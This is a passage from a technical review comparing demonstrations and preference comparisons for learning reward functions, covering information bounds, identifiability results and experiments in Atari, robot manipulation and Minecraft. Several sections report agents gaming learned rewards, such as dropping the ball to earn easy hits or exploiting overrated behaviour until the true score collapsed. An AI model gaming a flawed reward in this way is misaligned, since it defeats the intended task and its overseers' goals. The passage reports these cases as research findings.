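Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner may be wrong about which options a demonstrator considered, as with the driver who had never heard of the shortcut. If the demonstrator here does not know about route 2, they are choosing only between routes 1 and 3, and their choice does not help distinguish P from Q. A learner that assumes three options still raises its probability for P to 59 per cent. After ten such demonstrations that probability reaches 97 per cent, without any evidence for P. A comparison avoids the problem because the judge sees both options.

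A demonstration can teach the learner about more aspects of a task than a comparison can, because it is chosen from a larger set of options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. Preferring a path around the rug to a path over it shows that the rug is worth avoiding, but gives no information about the goal if both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that the goal is worth reaching, since the demonstrator could have stopped elsewhere.

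### Bits per answer and bits per hour

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two clips therefore gives at most 1 bit. (Letting the judge answer "equally good" raises the limit to about 1.6.) Identifying the right reward among 64 candidates takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. That requires at least 6 error-free choices, even if each one halves the remaining candidates.

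The 2017 researchers assumed that 5 per cent of answers would be wrong even for obvious pairs. At that error rate, each answer gives at most 0.71 bits, and the minimum number of answers rises to about 9. The learner needs more than this to be nearly certain of the right reward, or if the questions don't split the candidates evenly.

By this count, a million candidates need only about 20 perfect answers. Real systems use thousands, partly because a neural network can represent far more than a million rewards and partly because most answers carry much less than a bit. In the example above, the demonstration and the useful comparison each provide about 0.04 bits on average.

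Ibarz and colleagues estimated in 2018 that preferences provide a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. At three to five seconds per answer, a person gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour, and so at most about that many bits. The estimate is lower, as expected when many answers are predictable. If the learner can already predict an answer with 90 per cent confidence, the answer gives at most 0.47 bits, and at 95 per cent, at most 0.29.

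A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. A task with 4 actions and 20 steps has 4²⁰ possible action sequences, so one demonstration can convey up to 40 bits. With the same 4 actions, a 1,000-step recording could convey up to 2,000 bits. But most of this information is not about the reward. A driver who holds the wheel straight for 500 steps shows early on that the car should stay on the road, and the remaining steps add little. A driver who alternates between two equally good lanes is less predictable, but the choice of lane reveals nothing about the goal. If there are only 64 candidate rewards, a recording of any length can provide at most 6 bits about which one is right.

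A second demonstration of the same task repeats much of the first. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues got similar scores whether they used half the demonstrations or all of them. A demonstration also shows the learner a way to complete the task, which is useful but isn't captured by counting bits of information about the reward.

Two simulations show the advantage shifting from demonstrations to comparisons as data accumulates. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume a person who never chooses the worse option. Each comparison then gives one inequality, in which the preferred trajectory's return is at least as high as the other's. A demonstration gives an inequality for every action the demonstrator could have taken instead, so a 20-step demonstration with 4 possible actions at each step gives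 60, though many overlap. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of candidate rewards. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because they can rank any trajectory against any other, including bad ones that no expert would demonstrate.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern on grids of 25 by 25 cells, using a reward with three weights. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons narrowed it more slowly but eventually further. This took only ten queries, but the program chose them to be informative and the simulated person made no mistakes. Both simulations also count items of feedback instead of minutes, which favours demonstrations if they take longer to give.

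Nobody has established, in general, how many comparisons give a learner as much information as one demonstration. *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for combining several kinds of feedback, gives the learner 64 comparisons for each demonstration in grid worlds and two simple control tasks, but only 8 in a simulated lunar landing. These ratios are experimental design choices and do not measure how informative each kind of feedback is.

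### What no amount of data reveals

Some rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited demonstrations. A perfect demonstrator whose reward is P always takes route 1. They would do the same if routes 2 and 3 swapped returns, so no number of demonstrations can show which of those two is better. A single comparison between them would give some evidence.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward can never be detected from each kind of data. Its results cover many-step tasks with a finite number of states. The table applies them to some simple changes, assuming unlimited data and comparisons that follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

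| Change to the reward | Perfect demonstrations | Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Comparisons of whole trajectories | Comparisons of clips of any length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the returns of two routes the best demonstrator never takes | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Double every reward | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Pay part of a reward earlier | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
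| Pay more for a lucky outcome and less for an unlucky one, with the same average | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Change the reward for something that cannot happen | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Giving part of a reward earlier is an example of potential shaping. Suppose one reward function gives a courier 50 points for delivering a parcel. A second gives 20 points for picking the parcel up and 30 for delivering it, and takes the 20 back if the courier abandons the parcel or runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, every complete attempt has the same return under both, so comparisons of whole attempts cannot distinguish them. Comparisons of shorter clips can, because a clip of the pick-up alone is worth 20 points under the second function and nothing under the first. Failing to distinguish them is harmless, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best, even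 in a new environment.

Comparisons of clips seem to determine the reward almost completely, but this result depends on comparing clips of different lengths, down to single steps. Training systems usually compare clips of equal length, which leaves the reward's zero point undetermined, as with the agent that paced back and forth.

The result also depends on how people make mistakes. A judge who never errs reveals only which outcome is better. Such a judge would rank outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 the same way as outcomes worth 0, 1 and 1.5. But a coin toss between the worst and the best averages 5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it is better than a certain 1 only in the first case. A judge who follows the Boltzmann formula makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. The learner can therefore learn more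 from imperfect answers than from perfect ones, but only if the same pairs come up many times and the mistakes follow the formula. If β is unknown, the learner also can't tell whether every reward has been doubled, because doubling β has the same effect.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the agent will act optimally in the environment where the learner gathered its data, but they can matter a great deal in other environments. For example, if route 1 closes, an agent that learned from perfect demonstrations has no basis for choosing between routes 2 and 3.

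A subtler problem arises when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 5 points for either, and another gives 15 for A and −5 for B. Both average 5, and a demonstrator has to act before knowing the outcome, so the demonstrations look the same. In a new environment where A occurs nine times in ten, the averages are 5 and 13. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward fits all the old demonstrations and produces those averages in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend on where an action leads.

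Comparing a clip that ends in A with one that ends in B would distinguish the two rewards. Such comparisons still give no information about an outcome that is possible only in the new environment.

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity only if they leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds leave similar aspects undetermined within a single environment, and suggest collecting data in several. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Their method first picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then picks the feedback to collect in each. With the same amount of feedback, the rewards it learned led to better behaviour in unfamiliar environments than rewards learned from feedback spread uniformly.

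### How quickly the error falls

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive how many comparisons a learner needs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people follow the Bradley-Terry model. After n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most on the order of

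(1/κ) × √(d / n),

where κ measures how much the answers depend on small changes in the reward. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many. The same form of bound holds for comparisons of single actions and for comparisons of whole trajectories from the same starting point. For single choices, Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the √(d / n) rate.

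The bound measures error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. If the two options in each pair always contain the same number of left turns, the comparisons don't constrain the reward's weight on left turns. An agent trained on the best-fitting reward may then exploit an error in that weight. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which such an agent loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons it gets. A pessimistic learner, which lowers its reward estimates for options that the data covers poorly, avoids this, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For many-step tasks, their guarantee for the pessimistic learner assumes that it has an exact model of how the environment responds to each action.

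Zhu and colleagues also give what they describe as the first bound of this kind for maximum-entropy IRL. The error bound again shrinks as 1/√n for n demonstrations, but it includes a factor equal to the number of possible trajectories, again about 1.1 trillion for 4 actions and 20 steps. This is probably far too pessimistic, because maximum-entropy IRL uses the demonstrations only to estimate average feature totals, and the error in an average over n demonstrations shrinks as 1/√n however many other trajectories exist. Zhu and colleagues suggest that breaking each demonstration into many pairwise comparisons could improve the bound.

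The horizon has much less effect if people choose one action at a time according to Q*, which already counts the late consequences. The multiplier for demonstrations is then the number of actions, which is 4 here. Comparisons of two actions have the same bound as a single choice. As with regret, this works only if the person can foresee those consequences.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the theory for many-step tasks to several goals at once, with four possible answers to each comparison of trajectories. The loss function can then have several local minima, so training may settle on the wrong reward, and the bounds must account for this.

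Sharper results exist for learning from demonstrations, but they cover only single choices. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat an entire answer to a question as one action. The learner has a list of candidate rewards, each of which says which answers are good. If the demonstrator always gives a best answer, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's average reward grows as

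log(number of candidate rewards) / ε.

Going from 64 candidates to 4,096 therefore only doubles the requirement, just as it doubles the number of bits. Foster and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning grows in the same way, but it requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates. Joshi and colleagues require only that the right reward be among them. They show that cloning, which fits the demonstrator's choices as closely as possible, can fail under this weaker assumption. A question may have a vast number of correct answers, and how a demonstrator chooses among them does not show what makes them correct.

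Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that when the demonstrator is imperfect, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is how far the learner may fall short of the demonstrator. Suppose one of two answers is right and the demonstrator gives it 52 per cent of the time. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, the learner has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. That takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations, compared with about 100 at the 1/ε rate. The 1/ε rate returns if the learner can submit two answers and be scored on the better one, since it no longer has to choose between them, but a robot that gets only one attempt cannot do this.

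These results cover only single choices, in which the agent's actions do not affect later states, so they do not account for the compounding mistakes that make long tasks hard to imitate.

### Why a lopsided comparison says little

When one clip is obviously better, a person's answer is easy to predict, and the learner can infer little from it about how much better that clip is. Long clips make this more likely because small differences add up. Suppose one way of driving earns 0.1 more per step than another, and the learner wants to estimate that 0.1. The Fisher information in one answer, which measures how precisely the answer determines this difference, is H² × P × (1 − P), where H is the clip's length in steps and P is the chance that the person picks the better clip.

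| Steps in each clip | Difference in return | Chance of picking the better clip | Fisher information per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 20 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 92% | 44 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.45 |

Doubling the information in each answer halves the number of answers needed for the same precision. Longer clips help at first because they make a barely noticeable difference clear. After about 25 steps in this example, the answer becomes predictable. With 100-step clips, the person will almost certainly pick the better one whether it earns 0.1 or 0.12 more per step, so the learner cannot tell from the answer which of the two is true. If people also sometimes press the wrong key, those mistakes hide the small remaining difference in how often they pick the better clip.

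The κ in the bound from Zhu and colleagues reflects the same effect. It shrinks exponentially as the largest possible difference between two returns grows, and for whole trajectories that difference grows with the horizon. This is a worst case, because two long attempts can be close in quality, and comparing them is then as informative as comparing two short attempts that are equally close. A learner can look for such pairs, but needs a rough idea of the reward to recognise them.

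Lopsided comparisons are useful for getting that rough idea. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets that pair the best of N candidates with another one, so a larger N makes the pairs more lopsided. Their theory covers single choices, and the simulated judge always picks the better option. In tests with artificial data, a larger N gave more accurate rewards when there were few comparisons. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, because the lopsided pairs left out many comparisons between middling options.

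### A rough break-even point

A simple calculation illustrates when comparisons might overtake demonstrations. Suppose that the error after N comparisons is √(d/N), and that the error from demonstrations has levelled off at b, because the demonstrator's habits and limitations are the same in every new recording. The two errors are equal when

√(d/N) = b, or N = d/b².

With d = 10 features and b = 0.1, this gives 1,000 comparisons, or about an hour of work at the 2017 rate. The number depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. It falls to 250 if b is 0.2 and rises to 4,000 if b is 0.05. With 100 features and b = 0.1, it is 10,000.

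The formula leaves out a constant in front of √(d/N), and the break-even point grows with the square of that constant. If the constant is 2 instead of 1, the break-even point rises from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. The constant is larger when pairs are lopsided, judges are unreliable, or comparisons rarely involve the features that matter. A neural network has no short list of known features, so nobody can simply look up d for a reward model that learns from video.

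Task length affects learning from both comparisons and demonstrations. Errors in the reward learned from comparisons can hurt the agent's performance at every step, so its total loss may grow in proportion to the horizon. If the loss from demonstrations grows at the same rate, the point at which comparisons overtake demonstrations does not move. If small mistakes compound and the loss from demonstrations grows with the square of the horizon, comparisons overtake sooner on longer tasks. Long clips that produce lopsided answers have the opposite effect.

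Learning from comparisons can also stop improving, for example because people judge by regret while the learner assumes they add up rewards. If this mismatch adds a permanent error of 0.05, the break-even point in the first example moves from 1,000 to 4,000. If the permanent error is 0.1 or more, comparisons never overtake demonstrations.

*Labels or Preferences* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) solves a related budget problem for single predictions. A person can supply the true answer or, at a lower price, say which of two AI-generated guesses is closer to it. Without some true answers, the estimate does not settle on the correct value, however many preferences the budget buys. Preferences are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. This rule does not transfer directly to demonstrations because demonstrations, unlike true answers, can be wrong.

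## Results in games and robotics as the number of comparisons grows

The break-even formula shows what the crossing point depends on, but only experiments can show where it falls. The fullest early evidence comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on nine Atari games and varied the number of comparisons. In most runs they used synthetic labels based on the hidden game score. They compared four set-ups:

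- *Imitation only.* The agent copies the recorded play of an expert game tester and does no reinforcement learning.
- *Comparisons only.* The agent starts from scratch and trains on a reward model, as in the 2017 experiments but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.
- *Both.* The agent first imitates the recordings, then trains on the reward model. It keeps the recordings in memory, and training continues to favour the tester's actions in the situations they cover.
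- *Both, with automatic labels.* A program also pairs each of the earliest clips with a random clip from the recordings and marks the recording as better. Every early comparison yields two extra labels this way, at no cost in human time.

The study therefore uses demonstrations for imitation rather than for standard IRL. The automatic labels come closer to IRL because they train the reward model to favour behaviour that resembles the demonstrations, much as adversarial methods do, but no agent learned from an IRL reward alone.

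Each set-up with comparisons was run with budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 labels. Ibarz and colleagues allow an hour for 750 labels, so these budgets equal about 1.5, 2.3, 4.5 and 9 hours of labelling.

### What the comparisons added

About 1,000 comparisons, added to the demonstrations, were enough for agents to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. This does not show that 1,000 comparisons can replace demonstrations.

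Elsewhere in the paper, Ibarz and colleagues write that the combination beat imitation in eight games, all except *Private Eye*, and that in six it did so in every condition. The most natural reading is that the combination won with at least one comparison budget in eight games, with about 1,000 comparisons in seven, and in every condition in six.

The table shows average scores with 6,800 synthetic labels, next to the tester's own average.

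| Game | Human tester | Comparisons only | Both, with automatic labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BeamRider* | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
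| *Qbert* | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

In *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*, comparisons alone beat the tester's average, so they would have beaten even a perfect copy of the tester. In *Enduro* they did so at every budget, so the crossing point, where comparisons overtake imitation, is at 1,133 comparisons or fewer. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone made no progress at any budget, so there is no crossing point within the range tested. In the other four games, comparisons alone fell far short of the tester, but imitation also does badly in most Atari games, so these results are harder to interpret.

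Extra comparisons did not always help. Without demonstrations, doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 lowered the average score from 4,000 to 3,000 in *BeamRider* and from 7,800 to 5,800 in *Qbert*. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm could matter more than the number of labels. The 2017 algorithm scored 10,000 in *BeamRider* with 3,300 synthetic labels, but zero in *Enduro* with 5,500. A crossing point measured with one algorithm may therefore be wrong for another.

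Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In *Qbert*, five games recorded by the tester (about 84 minutes) and 1,133 comparisons took just under three hours in total. The resulting agent outplayed one trained on nine hours of comparisons alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the recordings lasted only 20 minutes, the time it takes to make about 250 comparisons. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, was enough to make a large difference. These figures exclude the time the tester had spent getting good at the games.

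### Why the ranking changed from game to game

The largest differences are due to exploration. An untrained agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye* almost never scores, so most synthetic labels are ties. The agent then has no reward to follow and keeps producing the same uninformative clips. Recorded demonstrations help because an agent that imitates them reaches places where it can score.

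Demonstrations hurt performance where the demonstrator was weak. In *Enduro*, the tester averaged 641 points, and an agent that kept favouring the tester's moves did worse than one that had never seen them. Gradually removing this bias towards the tester's actions raised scores in *Enduro* but lowered them in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In *Breakout*, the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. The tester never did this, so automatic labels that marked the tester's clips as better limited the agent's performance.

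*Seaquest* shows a weakness of comparisons when a task has delayed consequences. The player commands a submarine that must surface periodically, and scores far more by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. None of the agents learned to surface. The researchers had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and an agent could outweigh it with the points from staying down and shooting. The comparisons also failed to convey how much more the divers were worth, since error-free labels show only which clip is better. With demonstrations and the true score, the same algorithm reached 12,400.

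In some runs of the combined set-up, contractors answered the queries. Their labels worked about as well as the program's synthetic labels in most games, better in *BeamRider*, and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the contractors' answers were wrong. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the synthetic labels, performance hardly fell in most games, but it did fall in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

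The contractors' well-meant judgements caused more problems than their accidental errors. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down deaths, which the score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This kind of foresight had helped in the 2017 *Enduro* experiment, but here it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

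The researchers also trained new agents from scratch on frozen reward models taken from successful runs. This did not work significantly better than the usual method in any game, and it worked much worse in *H.E.R.O.*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The agents found behaviour that the model overrated, so the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. During normal training, fresh comparisons correct this. The models could be exploited partly because their rewards were imprecisely timed. The learned rewards tracked the true score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less precisely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

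### Twenty-five thousand queries for a drawer

Robot manipulation experiments used far more comparisons than the Atari experiments. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to learn more from each query. An agent that acts at random at the start of training produces incoherent clips that nobody can usefully compare. Their agent therefore explores before any queries begin, with a built-in reward for varied experience. The method also rescores all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old attempts.

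Even so, *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that the method needed 25,000 queries to learn to open a drawer. Other tasks in the same benchmark, a set of simulated household and manipulation tasks called Meta-World, took up to 50,000. A program answered these queries. A person answering 750 an hour would need about 33 hours for the drawer and 67 for the hardest tasks.

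One reason for these numbers is that many manipulation tasks have several stages. A judge cannot say where a robot should put a block until enough earlier comparisons have taught the robot to pick one up. Tasks with more stages therefore need more rounds of questions, whereas demonstrations cover all the stages from the start.

Hejna and Sadigh cut the number of queries by a factor of 20, to 1,250 for the drawer, by starting from a reward model already trained on ten other tasks. Their method uses meta-learning to find initial network weights that can be fitted to a new task in a few training steps on a handful of answers. Each time new answers arrive, it returns to those initial weights and refits the model to everything collected so far. On nearly all of six new tasks, the robots succeeded almost every time, whereas *PEBBLE* learned nothing useful from so few answers. On three of the tasks,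 the method did nearly as well with half as many queries.

The reduction in comparisons does not count those used for the ten earlier tasks. The researchers generated these automatically from known rewards in a simulator, so no one had to label them. If people had to provide them, the method would reduce the total number of comparisons only after it had been used to teach many related tasks.

Needing fewer queries made it practical for real people to answer them, which revealed a problem that synthetic labels had hidden. As in the 2017 experiments, the system favoured pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed. The two clips often looked identical to participants, differing perhaps by a slight change in the angle of a joint. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip these queries and mixed in more random ones. The pre-trained model then learned a window-closing task from human answers,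 while *PEBBLE* failed completely. *PEBBLE* did make progress on a door-closing task, because a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, a behaviour carried over from earlier tasks that this one did not require.

The researchers also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. The arm pushed a block towards two unseen targets and left it 19 and 6 centimetres away on average, compared with 28 and 17 for *PEBBLE*. These are short tasks, and no robot in the study learned from demonstrations, so the results show how many comparisons a manipulation task needs, but not whether demonstrations would have taken less human effort.

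### Several questions about each pair

On a long task, a judge may find it hard to say which of two attempts is better overall, for example when one robot serves toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), judges compared two whole attempts on several qualities, such as speed, hygiene or the placing of a cup. The researchers fixed the list of qualities for some tasks, and the judges wrote their own for others.

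A single reward model learns from all the answers. It takes the video and the name of a quality as input and scores each moment based on everything before it, so it can represent a required order of events. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour given the scores it received. At test time, the researchers give the policy high scores as input.

Researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm. Judges compared 239 to 325 pairs per task. In the table, "overall preference" means that judges gave one verdict per pair. In one version they judged as many pairs as in the freeform method, and in the other 800 to 1,625 pairs. The table shows success rates from 20 attempts per method.

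| Task | Cloning | Cloning, with successful robot attempts added | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Freeform preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
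| Average | 31% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Ordinary comparisons did no better here than cloning, and using several times as many raised the average by only one point. With 20 attempts per method, a single result can easily be off by ten points, but the freeform method's lead is too large to be due to chance.

Labelling was also about 1.85 times as fast per label, because a judge watches two long videos once and then answers several questions. In the toast task, judges gave about five answers per pair, so each pair still took roughly 2.7 times as long as a single overall verdict. But the version with more pairs took more human time than the freeform method, yet averaged 34 per cent.

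The researchers' plots of one table-setting attempt suggest a reason for the difference. Each freeform reward rose when the robot put down the plate or cup it concerned. The reward learned from overall verdicts jumped near the end, when the robot was not completing any particular step. Asking about each quality separately thus makes it easier to work out which of many steps earned the judge's approval.

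The training data for the three longer tasks included between 100 and 148 demonstrations, and every policy started from a large pretrained robot model, so the study is another test of comparisons added to demonstrations. The demonstrations were deliberately of mixed quality, which handicaps cloning. In one simulated task, the robot had to put away a piece of bread and then a can without dropping either, and the 300 demonstrations included wrong orders and drops. Cloning succeeded 4 per cent of the time. With 70 compared pairs, overall preferences reached 73 per cent and freeform preferences 84 per cent. When demonstrations mix good and bad attempts, a few dozen comparisons can be enough for the learner to work out which ones to follow.

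### Minecraft without a score

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested learning from people on much longer tasks. Entrants had to build agents that could find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The time limits in 2022 ranged from 3 minutes (3,600 steps) for the cave to 12 minutes (14,400 steps) for the house. None of the tasks had a reward function. The organisers supplied human demonstrations and let entrants collect up to ten hours of human feedback during the final training. Judges then watched videos of two agents at a time and picked the better agent, and a rating system converted their choices into scores.

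*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) report the results. Scores are relative to the other entries from the same year.

| Year and place | Team | Method | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, first | KAIROS | Imitation for moving around, an image classifier, hand-written scripts | 0.67 |
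| 2021, second | obsidian | IRL from the demonstrations | 0.61 |
| 2021, third | NotYourRL | Imitation, after a reward model failed to help | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.21 |
| 2022, first | GoUp | Cloning, object detectors, hand-written scripts | 0.73 |
| 2022, second | UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| 2022, third | voggite | Improved cloning | 0.06 |
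| 2022 | Organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.32 |
| 2022, ninth | KAIROS | Imitation combined with human comparisons | −0.36 |
| 2022, eleventh | KABasalt | Imitation followed by comparisons | −0.38 |

No leading team in 2021 used live human feedback. NotYourRL came closest, with a system modelled on the Atari study. The team ran out of time to collect human comparisons, so it wrote rules that ranked demonstrations above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model learned to predict these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy in every task, but the agent did not visibly improve. A model can separate expert play from random play without learning what makes a waterfall or an animal pen good.

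The second-placed entry, from the team Obsidian, is more informative about IRL. It used IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations how good each action is in the long run and derives both a policy and a reward from that. The entry clearly beat the cloning baseline, although the team had made other improvements too. Its policy had a memory, and agents with a memory learned to stay near the waterfall and finish, while those without one wandered off. The top three teams were close enough that a second round of judging might have reordered them.

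In 2022 two teams set out to use human comparisons, and both finished slightly below plain cloning. The gap is too small to show that comparisons made the agents worse. Conditions also favoured methods that need little practice. Teams had four days on one old graphics processor to train for all four tasks, and KABasalt spent much of its effort on getting incompatible software to work together. Still, no team in either year got comparisons to beat demonstrations on these tasks. Demonstrations did not solve the tasks either, since two expert players scored higher in 2022, at 2.17 and 2.43.

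The number of draws shows how hard long attempts are to compare. In 2022, judges called a draw in 28 per cent of cave-finding pairs and 44 per cent of pairs for the animal pen and the house. In 2021, they called a draw in 80 per cent of pairs across all tasks. A team training a reward model on whole attempts like these would have needed judges to watch minutes of video for each comparison, and the result would often have been a tie. Clips of a second or two would have been quicker to watch, but they would rarely show whether a house was any good.

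### Testing IRL against comparisons

The game and robot experiments and most of the Minecraft entries don't show how comparisons would fare against a reward inferred from demonstrations. The nearest recent test is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. In ten simulated driving and robot environments, they trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including comparisons and demonstrations, with 10,000 clips for each kind. To learn from a demonstration, they paired a clip of expert behaviour with a clip of random behaviour and labelled the expert's as better. This method infers a reward, so it is closer to IRL than cloning is.

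Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Demonstrations outperformed all other feedback on a swimming robot, and on a simulated humanoid they led to near-expert behaviour even though the learned reward barely resembled the true one. When the researchers added noise to the feedback, rewards learned from comparisons lost more of their accuracy than rewards learned from demonstrations, which were less accurate to begin with.

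The design favours demonstrations in one respect, because they came from the best available trained programs. It also matches the two methods by number of items rather than by human time. Someone able to control a humanoid robot expertly, if anyone can, would need far longer to produce 10,000 clips than to compare them. Clips of at most 50 steps also show little about consequences that appear later.

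A grid-world example in *MAVRL* suggests why neither kind of feedback is always better. Demonstrations determined the reward well along the expert's paths but left it uncertain over large areas. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the rewards learned from them were sometimes high in places that agents only pass through on the way to the goal. Much of the other recent work tries to combine the two. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) found that mixing types of feedback often helps when there is little of any one type. An earlier robot study, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019), used demonstrations to make later comparisons more efficient.

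Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology compare adversarial IRL with learning from preference comparisons, a relevant test that few other studies have run. Both used small simulated tasks and synthetic feedback, with four or five runs per result, so they deserve less weight than the studies above.

Bǎtrîneanu (2022), in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart from comparisons alone. It scored 171 with 250 comparisons, 162 with 800 and 208 with 1,400, and only the last passed the usual threshold of 195. An agent that began with adversarial IRL on 20 perfect demonstrations scored 425 after just 10 comparisons. Bǎtrîneanu describes this as a 93 per cent reduction in queries, though going from 1,400 to 10 is a 99 per cent reduction. The comparisons probably did not contribute to the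 higher score, because IRL alone had quickly reached almost 500 during training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that 20 good demonstrations beat 1,400 comparisons on this task.

The advantage disappeared when the demonstrations contained some random actions. The best agent trained on both sources used 1,400 demonstrations and 1,400 comparisons and scored 108, about half the score from comparisons alone. On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, even 1,400 perfect demonstrations did not reduce the number of queries needed, and results varied too much for the thesis to rank the methods.

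In *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ogurlu (2024) began the pole task with demonstrations and then added comparisons. Two perfect demonstrations were enough for IRL. With a less consistent demonstrator, who averaged 474 points, IRL did worse, and adding 100 or 300 comparisons made the learned reward worse still. Agents trained on the resulting reward averaged about 160 points. Ogurlu suspects that the flawed reward from the first stage impaired learning in the second, but did not test this. Because the algorithm failed on demonstrations this good, it may be fragile, and a different form of IRL might have worked better.

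In both theses, IRL needed very few perfect demonstrations to learn the pole task, but comparisons did not make up for imperfect ones. The task provides little evidence about long behaviour, because a bad push topples the pole within moments. None of these studies measures how long people would take to give each kind of feedback. There still seems to be no test that gives IRL and comparisons the same number of human hours on a long task.

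## Starting with demonstrations and then asking chosen comparisons

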